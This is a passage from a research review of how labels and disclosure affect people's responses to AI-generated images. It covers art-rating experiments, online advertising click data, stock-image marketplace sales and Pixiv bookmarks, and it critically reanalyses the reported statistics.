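The threat to jobs may not have changed which pictures the students enjoyed. They read that the company would consider cutting staff if the AI did well in their evaluation, so a student could like the AI picture more and still vote against it to protect jobs. The study also had no neutral group. Reading that AI would make artists' work easier may have made students more favorable to the AI pictures, in which case the difference overstates the effect of the threat. Researchers could address both problems by adding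 a group that reads nothing about jobs and by telling some participants that the company will never see their answers.

Artists also care about consent and pay, which the experiment did not cover. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) includes a survey of about 250 people, with questions about AI-generated work in the respondent's own style. 81% agreed that developers should have to disclose the images they use for training, and 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, but 46% called AI art models a positive development in art. At least 16 people must have held both of the last two views, so people can be concerned for artists without rejecting the technology.

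Asking for consent might not satisfy everyone. One participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, said that consent would make generative AI feel "a lot more ethical" but still worried that people would use the models to make derogatory images. Another saw AI-generated art as a product cut off from relationships between people.

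These are artists' views, and ordinary viewers may care less. To test this, researchers could show everyone the same AI-labelled picture, telling half of them that the artists behind the training images had agreed and been paid, and the other half that nobody had asked the artists. If the second group liked the picture less, moral concern would be affecting their reaction.

Concern about training data probably doesn't fully explain the label effect. Horton and colleagues (2023) found a label effect in an experiment they ran in 2017, years before the public disputes over training images. Wang and colleagues' captions reduced the effect without mentioning consent or jobs, although they could have done so by distracting people from those concerns. Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, also argues that copyright and job losses don't account for all the resistance to AI art.

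### Error or preference

Many of these researchers call the label effect a bias, which suggests that viewers are making a mistake. If so, labels put people off pictures they would otherwise enjoy, but if the effect reflects what people value, labels help them choose.

The preference for images labeled human-made may be a mistake, since the picture is the same under both labels. In most of these experiments every image was AI-generated, so the "human" paintings that participants preferred were also made by AI. The effect of captions is also hard to reconcile with a firm desire for human-made art. Adding about 30 words on what a painting shows removed 70% of the liking gap, although a caption doesn't change who or what made the painting.

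Viewers may also misunderstand how people use AI. Dolese describes skilled prompting as repeated choices and revisions, and notes that observers tend to overlook this work. Someone who values human effort could therefore undervalue an AI-assisted picture that took its maker days.

However, people often care where things come from. Bellaiche and colleagues cite research in which people preferred original artworks to identical forgeries, and few would call that irrational. Dolese argues that people value art partly as a trace of something a person did, with intention and effort that they can try to reconstruct from the finished work. Her paper reports no experiment, but the theory fits the pattern of ratings fairly well, since the label affects ratings of profundity and worth, which plausibly depend on a work's history, more than ratings of beauty.

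These viewers also shouldn't be faulted for believing false labels. Someone who wants human-made art and trusts a researcher's false label is misinformed, but their preference may still be consistent. Zhang and colleagues use the word "bias" throughout, but allow that lower ratings could be a rational way of defending human agency in art. Wang and colleagues likewise describe some ethical objections as value judgements rather than misunderstandings.

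Whether a lower rating is an error depends partly on what the viewer is rating. A label can't change how colourful a picture is, so scoring it lower for colour because of the label is a mistake. An AI label is relevant evidence about the effort and skill that went into a picture, though viewers can draw the wrong conclusion from it. There is no correct amount to like a picture, so a label's effect on liking is an error only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with what the viewer wants.

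The gap was larger after reflection, which somewhat supports the preference reading, because a careless prejudice should shrink when people stop to think. But Wang and colleagues told participants to think about what the painting was intended to mean, and that instruction may account for some of the gap.

A better test would first ask people whether the maker should affect how much they like a picture, and then give them accurate details of how each one was made. Any label effect that remained among people who say the maker shouldn't matter would be a mistake by their own standard. If people who say it should matter still showed a gap, that would be good evidence of a real preference for human work.

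## What people click on in advertising

People who see an online advertisement usually don't know whether a person or AI made the image, and they aren't asked what they think of it. Their clicks can therefore show how they respond to AI-generated images when they aren't thinking about art or AI.

### Comparing advertisements within one campaign

In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) used data from Taboola, which places advertisements on sites such as MSN and NBC News. The data cover every English-language advertisement active on the platform from 3 June to 15 August 2023. These advertisements were shown over 16 billion times and received 116 million clicks. On 12 July, Taboola released a free tool that makes images with the generator Stable Diffusion 2. An advertiser types a description and chooses from several results. Taboola did not tell viewers which images were AI-generated.

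Only 6% of advertisers had used the tool by mid-August, and they may have differed from the rest or tried it only in certain campaigns. Exner and colleagues therefore compared "sibling" advertisements, which the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign and product. Some siblings had AI-generated images and others had human-made ones. Advertisers tend to keep successful advertisements running, so the researchers stopped counting all the siblings in a group once the advertiser withdrew one of them. The comparison covered 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers, in 1,186 groups of about four. About a quarter of the advertisements had AI-generated images.

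Across all these advertisements, AI-generated images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, about 17% higher than the 0.65% for human-made ones. But when the researchers compared each image only with its siblings, the odds of a click were 7% lower for the AI-generated images, or 4% lower after adjusting for the wording, the price of the advertising space and visual features of the image. Neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

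The two results can differ because some campaigns attract far more clicks than others. Slides by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, also titled *AI in disguise*, show four pairs of sibling advertisements, with headlines such as "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" Both advertisements in one pair had click-through rates of about 0.5%, while the rates in the other three pairs were between 1.3% and 2%. Within a pair, the rates never differed by more than a third of a percentage point.

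Suppose one campaign gets a 1% click-through rate and another gets 0.5%, regardless of which images they use. If two thirds of the AI-generated images' impressions come from the first campaign, but only one third of the human-made images' do, the overall rate will be 0.83% for the AI-generated images and 0.67% for the human-made ones. The AI-generated images would seem better even though they made no difference in either campaign.

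In the sibling comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted estimate runs from about 13% lower odds of a click to 6% higher, so the comparison does not prove that the two kinds of image work equally well.

The study also isn't a true randomised experiment, because Taboola's software determines who sees each advertisement. Within groups of sibling advertisements, those with AI-generated images got roughly a quarter fewer impressions per day. Exner and colleagues treat this as no difference because it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). More reassuringly, their results held when they used only data from the first few days of each advertisement, before the software had much data on who clicked on it.

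Results also varied by advertiser. Smaller and less experienced advertisers benefited more from AI-generated images. Companies that buy advertisements to bring people to pages full of more profitable advertisements got fewer clicks with AI-generated images than with human-made ones. Exner and colleagues suspect that these companies had already perfected their usual method. As in the studies of paintings, AI-generated images may do best when compared with weaker human-made ones.

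### Images that look AI-made

Exner and colleagues tested whether viewers avoid images that seem AI-generated. Five online workers rated each of the 1,751 images in the sibling advertisements on a five-point scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". The researchers converted these ratings into a looks-like-AI score from 0 to 1.

AI-generated images averaged 0.49 and human-made ones 0.38. Raters judged 47% of the AI-generated images to be probably or definitely human-made, and 25% of the human-made ones to be probably or definitely AI-generated. The table shows the overall click-through rates and counts images that left raters unsure as not looking AI-made.

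| | Did not look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These rates mix campaigns, so the researchers also estimated the effect of the score among siblings. Their model gives the difference between an AI-generated image and a human-made image with the same score:

log of the odds ratio = 0.2872 − 0.5175 × looks-like-AI score

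At a score of 0, the odds of a click on the AI-generated image are exp(0.2872), or about 1.33, times those for the human-made one. Because clicks are so rare, the odds are almost equal to the click-through rate, so a human-made image with a rate of 0.65% would compare with about 0.86% for the AI-generated one.

| Looks-like-AI score of both images | Odds of a click on the AI-generated image, relative to the human-made one |
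|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.79 |

The advantage disappears at a score of about 0.55 (0.2872 / 0.5175). The average AI-generated image scored just below this, so the model is consistent with the lack of an average difference.

The figures at the two ends of the table are less certain than they look. Only 6% of the AI-generated images were in the "definitely human-made" category and 8% in the "definitely AI-generated" category. At a score of 0, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.10 to 1.62. The published standard errors aren't enough to tell whether the disadvantage at a score of 1 is statistically significant.

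The model also adjusts for visual features such as colour, contrast and a software rating of aesthetic quality, so the 1.33 compares images that are equally attractive by these measures. If AI-generated images get more clicks because they are more attractive, the figure excludes that part of their advantage.

Exner and colleagues interpret the pattern as aversion to AI. But viewers can't see an image's true source, so if suspicion alone put them off, looking AI-made should reduce clicks equally for human-made and AI-generated images. In the model, the odds of a click fall by half between a score of 0 and a score of 1 for AI-generated images, but by only 16% for human-made ones, and the smaller drop isn't statistically significant.

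Visible mistakes could explain the difference. A distorted hand shows that an image is AI-generated and also makes it a worse picture, while a human-made image may look AI-made only because its colours are bright. The researchers measured colour, sharpness and faces, but these measurements would not necessarily detect mistakes such as an extra finger.

### Which features give an image away

Exner and colleagues compared the features that made raters suspect AI with those that were actually more common in the AI-generated images.

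| Feature | Effect on raters | In AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Intense colour | Looks AI-made | More common |
| Warm colours | Looks AI-made | More common |
| Visible text | Looks AI-made | Less common |
| High aesthetic score | Looks human-made | More common |
| Small or medium-sized faces | Looks human-made | Less common |
| Large faces | Looks human-made | Possibly more common |
| High contrast | No clear effect | More common |

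Raters were right about colour, but they wrongly took text as a sign of AI, when Stable Diffusion 2 rarely produced it. Exner and colleagues write in one passage that people associate text with human work, but their regression shows the opposite. The features together explain only about 12% of the variation in the looks-like-AI score, so raters must have relied mostly on things the researchers did not measure.

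The finding on aesthetics reversed in a later version of the paper. A summary of that version, *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026), reports the same main result from the same 4,633 advertisements, but a high aesthetic score now makes an image look AI-made. This may be because the model changed. The summary slides list six extra visual features, including visual complexity and depth of field, and adding related features to a regression can reverse the sign of an existing feature's coefficient. In both versions, large faces make an image look human-made and intense colour makes it look AI-made, so those two results are more dependable.

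Because Stable Diffusion 2 dates from 2022, Exner and colleagues also remade a sample of 48 AI-generated advertising images with Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, both from 2024. The new versions looked less AI-made, although the difference was borderline for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (p = 0.051). Their scores for how AI-made they looked still ranged from 0.28 to about 0.75, and the average was not significantly different from 0.5.

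Both generators are well behind the best of 2026. If the model still holds, images from current systems should get more clicks on average, because more of them will have low scores. Fewer visible mistakes would also increase clicks, even if viewers don't care whether an image is AI-generated. But advertisers and human designers have also changed since 2023, so testing this prediction requires new click data.

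### Advertisements that AI makes, edits or labels

Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose tested whether AI works better when it makes an entire advertisement or edits a human design. According to Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), advertisements made entirely by AI increased clicks by up to 19% compared with human experts' work, while AI-edited ones brought no significant improvement.

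In the experiment described in MBI Deep Dives' *Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment*, the human-made advertisements came from a beauty retailer's past campaigns. The researchers used Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E to edit some of them, for example by adding faces or nature scenes, and to make others from scratch. They asked nearly 700 people how likely they would be to buy the products, then ran the advertisements in a four-month Google campaign for cosmetics brands.

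In the laboratory, AI editing made the advertisements seem less realistic, which lowered people's stated willingness to buy. Advertisements made entirely by AI produced stronger emotions and were easier to take in at a glance. Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found the same difference between creating and editing advertisements with AI in *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, an earlier version of the study without the Google campaign.

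The best results came when AI also redesigned the product's packaging, which raised clicks by about another 15%. That comparison changes the product as well as the advertisement. People who click may be disappointed if the shop still sells the product in its old packaging.

Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post from a company that sells AI advertising tools, gives the click-through rates.

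| Advertisement | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Made by human experts, no AI label | 3.73% |
| Made entirely by AI, no label | 4.44% |
| Made or edited by AI, with a label | 2.56% |

The campaign had 105,999 impressions across ten kinds of advertisement. If each kind received a tenth of them, the 0.71-point lead of the AI-made advertisements has a margin of error of about half a point, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 5% to 33%.

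The widely quoted finding that disclosure cuts clicks by 31.5% compares labelled AI advertisements with unlabelled human-made ones. Their click rates were 2.56% and 3.73%, which give the same figure apart from rounding. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* and HackerNoon's *Surprising Study Reveals the Right Way to Use Visual AI in Advertising* give the human-made baseline, but NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* leaves it out, which makes the figure sound like the effect of the label alone.

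The figure is useful for an advertiser deciding whether to replace human-made advertisements with labelled AI ones. To find the effect of the label, however, one must compare the same AI-made advertisements with and without it. Fully AI-made advertisements had a click-through rate of 4.44% without the label, and a fall from there to 2.56% is a loss of 42%. This is approximate, because the 2.56% seems to cover both AI-made and AI-edited advertisements. Without a label, AI-edited advertisements did about as well as human-made ones, so their loss would be nearer to 31%.

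On a common scale, these losses are about the same size as the label effects in laboratory experiments, which lower liking by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Multiplying the logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 gives an approximate effect in standard deviations, which is 0.2 for a 31% loss and 0.3 for a 42% loss. The losses look much larger as percentages because only the few most interested people click on an advertisement, so a small drop in its average appeal can remove a large share of the clicks.

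### Where disclosure does less harm

A label's effect depends partly on the reason an advertiser gives for using AI. *The Impact of Generative AI Images on Consumer Attitudes in Advertising* (2025) reports three small experiments at Hankyong National University in South Korea. When people were not told the source of advertising images, their attitudes to AI-generated and human-made ones did not differ significantly. Another 79 people, who were told the source, had more favourable attitudes to the human-made image (d = 0.52). With so few people, the true difference could be very small or very large.

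In the third experiment, 209 people also read why the advertiser had used AI. They rated an AI-generated image about as highly as a human-made one if the reason was to protect people's privacy. If the reason was to save money, they trusted the advertisement less and were less willing to buy. This suggests that people who react to a label are partly judging the advertiser.

The same article cites an experiment by Hanson and colleagues in which obvious signs of AI raised online engagement but worsened attitudes to the advertisement and the brand. A company that measured only engagement would have considered this a success, but people may have responded because the AI annoyed them.

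Labels can have little effect if few people see them. Google puts its AI disclosure in a panel that viewers open through a menu or an information icon. In some places, including the European Union, India and New York, it also adds a visible notice to the ad, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Google Adds AI Transparency Features for Ad Placements*. Lee's team tested visible labels, so the 31.5% figure doesn't cover ads with only the hidden panel. Comparing clicks before and after Google introduced the notices, in places with and without them, would test disclosure on a much larger scale.

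### Choosing images by their clicks

How well an AI-generated image does in a campaign depends heavily on how many others the advertiser tried first. In early 2024, a company that sells online marketing courses ran banner advertisements on Meta's advertising platform. One used a stock photograph that a marketing expert had chosen, showing two hands holding puzzle pieces at sunset. Software turned the photograph into a written prompt, and seven image generators each made a version from the unrefined prompt.

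The DALL·E 3 version had a click-through rate of 0.80%, compared with 0.53% for the photograph in the same test. This lead of about 50% remains significant after allowing for its being the best of seven AI-generated images. But the other six had rates between 0.40% and 0.54%, and all seven together had a rate of 0.52%, the same as the photograph's rate across both parts of the campaign.

The test used only one image per generator, so it can't show that DALL·E 3 is better at making advertisements in general. Its picture showed the puzzle from the viewer's perspective, which a photographer could have done too. But an image from DALL·E 3 cost about four cents and the stock photograph cost nine dollars, so an advertiser could afford to generate many images, test them and keep the best one.

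Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, automated the search for Instagram ad images for an outdoor-activities company. Their system generates landscape backgrounds and chooses among them using two models, one that predicts whether the company's managers would accept an image and one that predicts its click-through rate. Over nine rounds, the researchers tested the images expected to improve the models most and used the results to update the predictions. Few images did well on both measures, so choosing for clicks alone would often have produced images that the managers rejected.

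According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), the final AI-generated images had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's images. AI-generated images chosen only for aesthetic quality averaged 0.78%, but their rates varied so much that, if each batch had about ten images, their lead over the designer's could easily be due to chance.

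The 0.98% therefore mainly reflects the value of nine rounds of audience feedback. A fairer comparison would give the designer the same feedback as the AI. The designer would need far longer to make each new batch, which gives AI a real advantage for advertisers, but in speed and cost rather than in what people like to look at.

The advantage also fell from about 50% to 4% in a second test eighteen months after the first. The system's images had a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's new human-designed campaign. The researchers had not retrained the system, and the second test took place during a busy booking season, when people may have been keen to click on almost any travel advertisement.

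Developers can also train image generators to meet an advertiser's goal. University of Hamburg's *New Paper in the Journal of Marketing* (2025) reports that generators trained for goals such as attention or interest in buying often produced more effective advertisements than traditional methods did. As in the Instagram campaign, these images had been optimised for the response the researchers measured.

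### What happens after the click

Exner and colleagues also measured how often clicks led to a conversion, meaning an action the advertiser wanted, such as a sale. In campaigns aimed at purchases, they found no significant difference between AI-generated and human-made images. They conclude that AI-generated images can bring more clicks without sacrificing conversions. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% lower odds of a conversion for AI-generated images to 46% higher, so the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a large gain.

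In another test, human-made advertisements scored higher than AI-made ones on predicted sales. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes how researchers worked with the market research firm Ipsos to pair existing advertisements for ten brands, including Visa and Cheerios, with versions made entirely by AI from the same brief. They showed the 20 advertisements to 3,000 people in the United States. On Ipsos's measure for predicting short-term sales, the human-made advertisements averaged 11 points above the benchmark and the AI-made ones averaged five points below it.

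Suspicion of AI probably did not cause this gap. Only 13% of viewers of the AI-made advertisements were at least somewhat confident that AI had made them, the same share as for the human-made ones. The AI-made advertisements did best with simple briefs about a product and were weaker at storytelling and emotion. However, the human-made ones were finished campaigns from before 2021, which the brands had already approved and some viewers may have remembered. The score was also predicted from viewers' responses rather than measured from what they bought.

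Clicks measure trust even less directly. Tarre (2026), in *Study finds AI ads rival humans when visuals build trust*, reports on Taboola's publicity for the sibling study, which links higher click-through rates to visual cues that people associate with trust. The study measured whether images looked AI-made, but it didn't measure whether viewers trusted the advertiser. Someone may click on an ad for a suspiciously cheap product out of curiosity and trust the seller less than before.

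Click-through rates also depend on a very small share of impressions. At Taboola's average rate of 0.71%, an advertisement shown 1,000 times gets about seven clicks. If a new image attracts two more clicks but irritates 200 people who scroll past, the click-through rate still rises by more than a quarter.

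## What buyers and viewers choose on image platforms

Stock-image sites license pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. If a site labels its AI-generated images, its sales records show what people buy when they know the source.

### A marketplace that let AI images in

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest of these sites, which it doesn't name. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and every image costs the same. In December 2022 the site announced that it would let artists sell AI-generated images, starting six months later. Artists must label any image made wholly or partly with AI, and those caught lying lose their accounts. For copyright reasons, the site still bars AI from "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news.

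The researchers collected 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists and sorted them into 1,841 small markets, each defined by a search term. AI images are allowed in most of these markets, such as "tennis ball", but remain forbidden in the 395 defined by brand names, such as Starbucks and Chanel.

Goldberg and Lam used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, because the market for stock images might have grown or shrunk even without AI. Suppose artists add 40 images a month to a typical open market before the change and 85 after it, while a typical brand market goes from 40 to 36. Judging by the brand market, the open one would also have fallen to 36 without AI. The estimated effect is the increase from 36 to 85, or 136%.

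The method works only if the two kinds of market would otherwise have followed the same trend. They mostly did before the announcement, but they differed in other ways, with buyers purchasing 82% of new images in the brand markets and only 24% in the open ones. Artists could also distort the comparison by moving from open markets to brand markets, for example by photographing Starbucks cups instead of tennis balls, which would make the losses in the open markets look too large. When the researchers gave more weight to the brand markets least similar to each open market, the estimated fall in non-AI production shrank from 20% to 13%.

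### Production and sales

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, the abstract of a talk at Northwestern University, gives newer estimates from the same project.

| Change in markets open to AI | May 2025 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
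| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper is better known for a 78% rise in production and a 39% rise in sales. Both figures are differences between logarithms, which understate large percentage increases. The production difference of 0.786 means that production grew by a factor of exp(0.786), or 2.19, which is a rise of 119%. The newer production estimate of 136% is therefore only slightly higher, although comparing it with 78% makes it look nearly twice as large.

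The sales estimate changed a lot, for reasons not given in the abstract. It was already fragile in 2025 because the researchers could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how many times. They assumed that every sale happened in the month the image was published. When they instead spread the sales over later months, following the pattern in a smaller sample, the rise in total sales dropped from 48% to 13%. The loss for non-AI images hardly changed, at 34%. The evidence that human artists lost sales is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the whole market grew.

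In both versions, sales of non-AI images fell by more than their production. Artists made fewer of them, and buyers also bought a smaller share of those on offer. Either buyers switched to AI images or they had more trouble finding the human-made ones among so many new pictures.

Sales grew most for less common subjects. In the 2025 version, they rose by 63% in markets that had fewer than 374 images before the change, and by 35% in larger ones. AI may have supplied pictures that nobody had thought worth the cost of a photo shoot. Sales also rose more in markets for pictures of people (59%) than in other markets (33%), perhaps because AI removes the need to hire models.

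### Preference and volume

Waikar (2025), in the Stanford business school article *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, describes consumers as choosing AI-generated images over human-made ones. Total sales can't show this, because the number of AI images on offer also grew.

Subtracting the non-AI estimates from the totals suggests that artists on this site were adding almost two AI-generated images for every human-made one. Suppose the AI label puts buyers off as much as it does ordinary viewers in the laboratory, so that they pick the human-made image from a pair 58% of the time. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a buyer who sees one human-made image and two AI-generated ones will still pick an AI-generated one 58% of the time, because there are more of them.

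The share of AI images that sell, compared with the share of human-made images that sell, is a better guide to preference. Goldberg and Lam don't give this share for AI images, but one of their robustness checks estimates changes in the number of images instead of percentages, which allows a rough calculation of the share for an average open market.

| Per month | Human-made, before | Human-made, after | AI-generated, after |
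|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 37 | 31 | 59 |
| Images sold | 8.1 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Share sold | 22% | 14% | 12% |

By this calculation, AI images sold almost as often as human-made ones. The uncertainty is large, since the standard error on human-made sales alone would allow a share from 4% to 25%. The same subtraction with the 2026 percentages also suggests that AI images sold less often, by about a seventh. In a different estimate from the 2025 paper, however, the share sold fell by 4.8 percentage points for all images and by 5.6 points for non-AI images, which is possible only if AI images sold a little more often than the rest.

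The paper also reports that non-AI images made up 64% of monthly production after the change, but the table implies about a third. The 64% figure may include the six months before AI images went on sale. Given these inconsistencies, the data show no strong preference either way.

According to Goldberg's abstract, the sales rate of non-AI images fell by 5%, which probably means five percentage points, the unit used in the 2025 version. If sales fell by 28% and production by 15%, the share of images sold would fall by about 15%, not 5%. A five-point drop from 24% would make an artist's new image about a fifth less likely to sell.

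Even exact shares would not measure taste alone. An AI image may go unsold because hundreds of others show the same sunset, or sell because nobody else has drawn a particular machine part. The site could test preference directly by randomly varying how high AI images appear in search results and recording which images buyers choose.

Books show a similar gap between supply and demand. Ginsburg and Dhillon (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran AI-detection software on 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction on Amazon. Books with substantial AI text made up a large share of the catalogue but a smaller, though growing, share of sales. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether they contained AI text, so a label can't have put readers off. From 2023 to 2026, the number of books with sales in a given quarter grew about 19-fold while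 revenue grew about ninefold, so average revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

### Why labelled images sell

Buyers on this marketplace bought images labelled as AI-generated in large numbers, even though people in laboratory studies rate images lower when they carry an AI label. This is partly because the label has only a small effect on how much people like an image.

Stock buyers also want something different from what the experiments measure. A journalist writing about petrol prices who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car can use an AI-generated one without admiring it. An AI label most affects judgements of skill, creativity and worth, which matter less to the journalist than whether the picture fits the article. The article's readers may never see the label.

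Because prices are fixed, these sales can't be explained by AI images being cheaper, which makes them more impressive. But buyers who think an AI image is worth less can't offer less for it, so the lower valuations found in experiments would affect sales only if buyers decided not to buy. Subscribers have already paid for their monthly allowance, which makes it easier to accept an image they wouldn't have bought separately.

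Search also affects what buyers choose, because the site ranks images mainly by how well their titles and tags match the buyer's keywords. A large supply of well-tagged AI images will therefore appear in many searches. Business buyers also like pictures that nobody else has used, partly because fresh images help their own pages rank higher in search results. Nearly three quarters of the images in the study had never sold, so unused pictures were plentiful, but AI lets artists add new ones on almost any subject.

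Every AI image in the study had a label, so the data can't show how many more would have sold without one. Buyers who object strongly may also have left the platform or filtered out AI images. In a discussion on Adobe's user forum, *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), one person says they cancelled an Adobe Stock trial because they could make AI images themselves without paying $30 a month.

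This complaint came from one customer, but it raises a problem for stock sites because people who are happy with AI images may not need to buy them. Goldberg and Lam thought this unlikely on the platform they studied, where buyers pay largely for reliable sourcing and copyright. But in early 2026, according to MarketBeat, Adobe executives acknowledged that the company's standalone stock business, worth about $450 million, was shrinking faster than expected. Barchart links the decline to a wider shift towards generative AI. If customers are leaving to make their own pictures, a stock site's sales will understate the demand for AI images.

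### Bookmarks on Pixiv

Visitors to Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, look at pictures for enjoyment and bookmark the ones they like. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examined 10.5 million Pixiv posts from April 2021 to March 2023. In October 2022, the company Anlatan released NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at anime and manga styles.

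The researchers also used difference-in-differences to compare illustrations with comics. A comic character has to look the same in every panel, but NovelAI tended to change details such as buttons or hair. By November 2022, AI-generated posts made up about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics.

After the launch, established illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts relative to comic artists. The drop was 14.3% among those who used their posts mainly to sell subscriptions, books or commissions, and about 15% among the most prolific 1%. The least active half uploaded 7% more, possibly because AI helped them with sketches. Fewer than 0.5% of established creators posted AI work themselves, while illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of all AI-generated content.

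Human-made illustrations also received 28.5% to 32.4% fewer bookmarks per post, relative to comics. Even if viewers had no preference for AI, the volume of AI posts could explain more than half of this loss, and perhaps nearly all of it if the AI share kept growing. If viewers save as many illustrations as before and don't care who made them, a 22% AI share takes 22% of the bookmarks from human illustrators. Human comic artists lose 4% in the same way, which leaves a relative fall of 19%. A gap between illustrations and comics had already opened in the two months before the launch, which the researchers partly attribute to an unusually large comics fair.

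The losses were greatest where AI users were most active. Many Pixiv artists draw characters from existing series, and the researchers measured how many AI posts newcomers added to each series. When newcomers added half as many posts a month as a series had received before the launch, its human-made illustrations lost about 45% more of their bookmarks than those in a series with no AI posts. If viewers had spread their attention evenly across all the posts, the loss would have been a third. The rest may reflect a preference for AI images, but AI users may also have chosen series whose audiences behaved differently for other reasons.

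Whether viewers bookmarked AI posts more or less than human ones depends on which posts are compared. In their first three months, AI illustrations in Kim and colleagues' sample received an average of 63 bookmarks a month, and human-made ones received 75. But the sample covers only creators who were already on the site, which leaves out the newcomers who made most AI posts. The human average also includes the 18 months before the launch, when human illustrators had less competition. If bookmarks fell by about 30% afterwards, AI posts may have done as well as or better than human-made posts from the same months.

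*Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei, 2024) is more complete, covering 15.2 million Pixiv artworks from 2022 and 2023, including those by newcomers. AI-generated works received 32% of bookmarks in April 2023, about the same as their share of new artworks, so the average AI work was saved about as often as the average human one. The average AI work also had fewer views, as AI's share of views was about eight percentage points below its share of artworks. Viewers who disliked AI works could hide them, so those who saw them were probably more sympathetic to AI than most.

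AI works did better than human ones in the middle and lower parts of the popularity range, but they did not match the most popular human works. AI works received only 12% of comments, perhaps because people will save a picture for its own sake but prefer to talk to somebody who drew it. The arrival of AI increased the number of new artworks by half, but total views and comments did not grow in proportion.

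### More variety, but crowded together

Goldberg and Lam reported in 2025 that AI had increased the variety of stock images. Goldberg told Waikar that the AI-generated images are "not just copies of one another or of existing images." But the 2026 abstract describes AI-generated images as heavily concentrated in a few visual characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. The 2025 version used software to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers. It then calculated how far new images were from the market's old average and how much those distances varied. Neither calculation shows whether the AI images resemble each other.

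If five photographs sit at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, their standard deviation is 1.4. Adding five identical AI images at position 8 raises it to 2.7. The market is more spread out and buyers have a new option, but four of the five additions are redundant.

The 2025 paper already contained signs of this. In plots of a few randomly chosen markets, AI images mostly appeared away from the existing photographs but were crowded together. The increase in variety was also modest in the main results, where the spread grew by 0.005 from an average of 0.081, or about 6%, although the introduction puts the increase at 28% to 35%. Among non-AI images alone, the spread fell slightly.

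Pixiv's subjects became more concentrated too. Wei measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every subject tag is equally common and approaches 1 when a few tags dominate. The index rose from 0.85 in October 2022 to 0.90 in April 2023, but it did not rise when pictures of female characters were excluded. The share of adult images also grew, from about 20% to over 30%. AI users seem to have added many more pictures of already popular subjects, whereas on the stock site they also added new subjects. The users' choice of prompts could explain this pattern, as could the way developers train image generators.

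Human artists on both sites moved away from crowded subjects. According to the 2026 stock-image abstract, non-AI artists shifted into niches. On Pixiv, Kim and colleagues looked at the 15% of illustrators whose usual tags had attracted the most AI posts. Before the launch, about 20% of the tags these illustrators used were ones that AI posts later crowded, and that share then fell by about two percentage points. Illustrators whose favourite series had filled with AI posts also began to draw characters from slightly more series. These changes over six months are small, but they mean that AI can change the human-made pictures on a site even when the artists never use it.

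### What platform rules do to artists

Artists may react to a rule on AI before any AI images arrive. On the marketplace Goldberg and Lam studied, production of non-AI images in the open markets fell by 14% in the six months between when the rule was announced and when it took effect. Buyers had no new AI images to switch to during that time.

Artists became less active on the Chinese art platform Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, and more active on another Chinese platform, Graffiti Kingdom, after it banned AI-generated art. Compass Lexecon's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026) summarises a study by Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose that attributes both changes to what the decisions signalled about the platform's view of artists, rather than to the tool or the enforcement of the ban. According to NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*,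 artists worried most about being replaced, poor-quality work and copyright.

On Lofter, popular artists and those who also posted elsewhere cut back the most. Some of the gain from a ban may therefore come from artists moving their work between sites. If so, a ban on every site would produce a smaller gain. The study measured artists' activity, so it doesn't show whether viewers were happier with either policy.

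Pixiv allowed AI images but, from late October 2022, required labels on them, ranked them separately from human works and let users hide them. It showed both kinds by default. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human-made art to protect artists' share of attention. But human illustrators lost bookmarks while Pixiv already had separate rankings, so stronger separation might be necessary.

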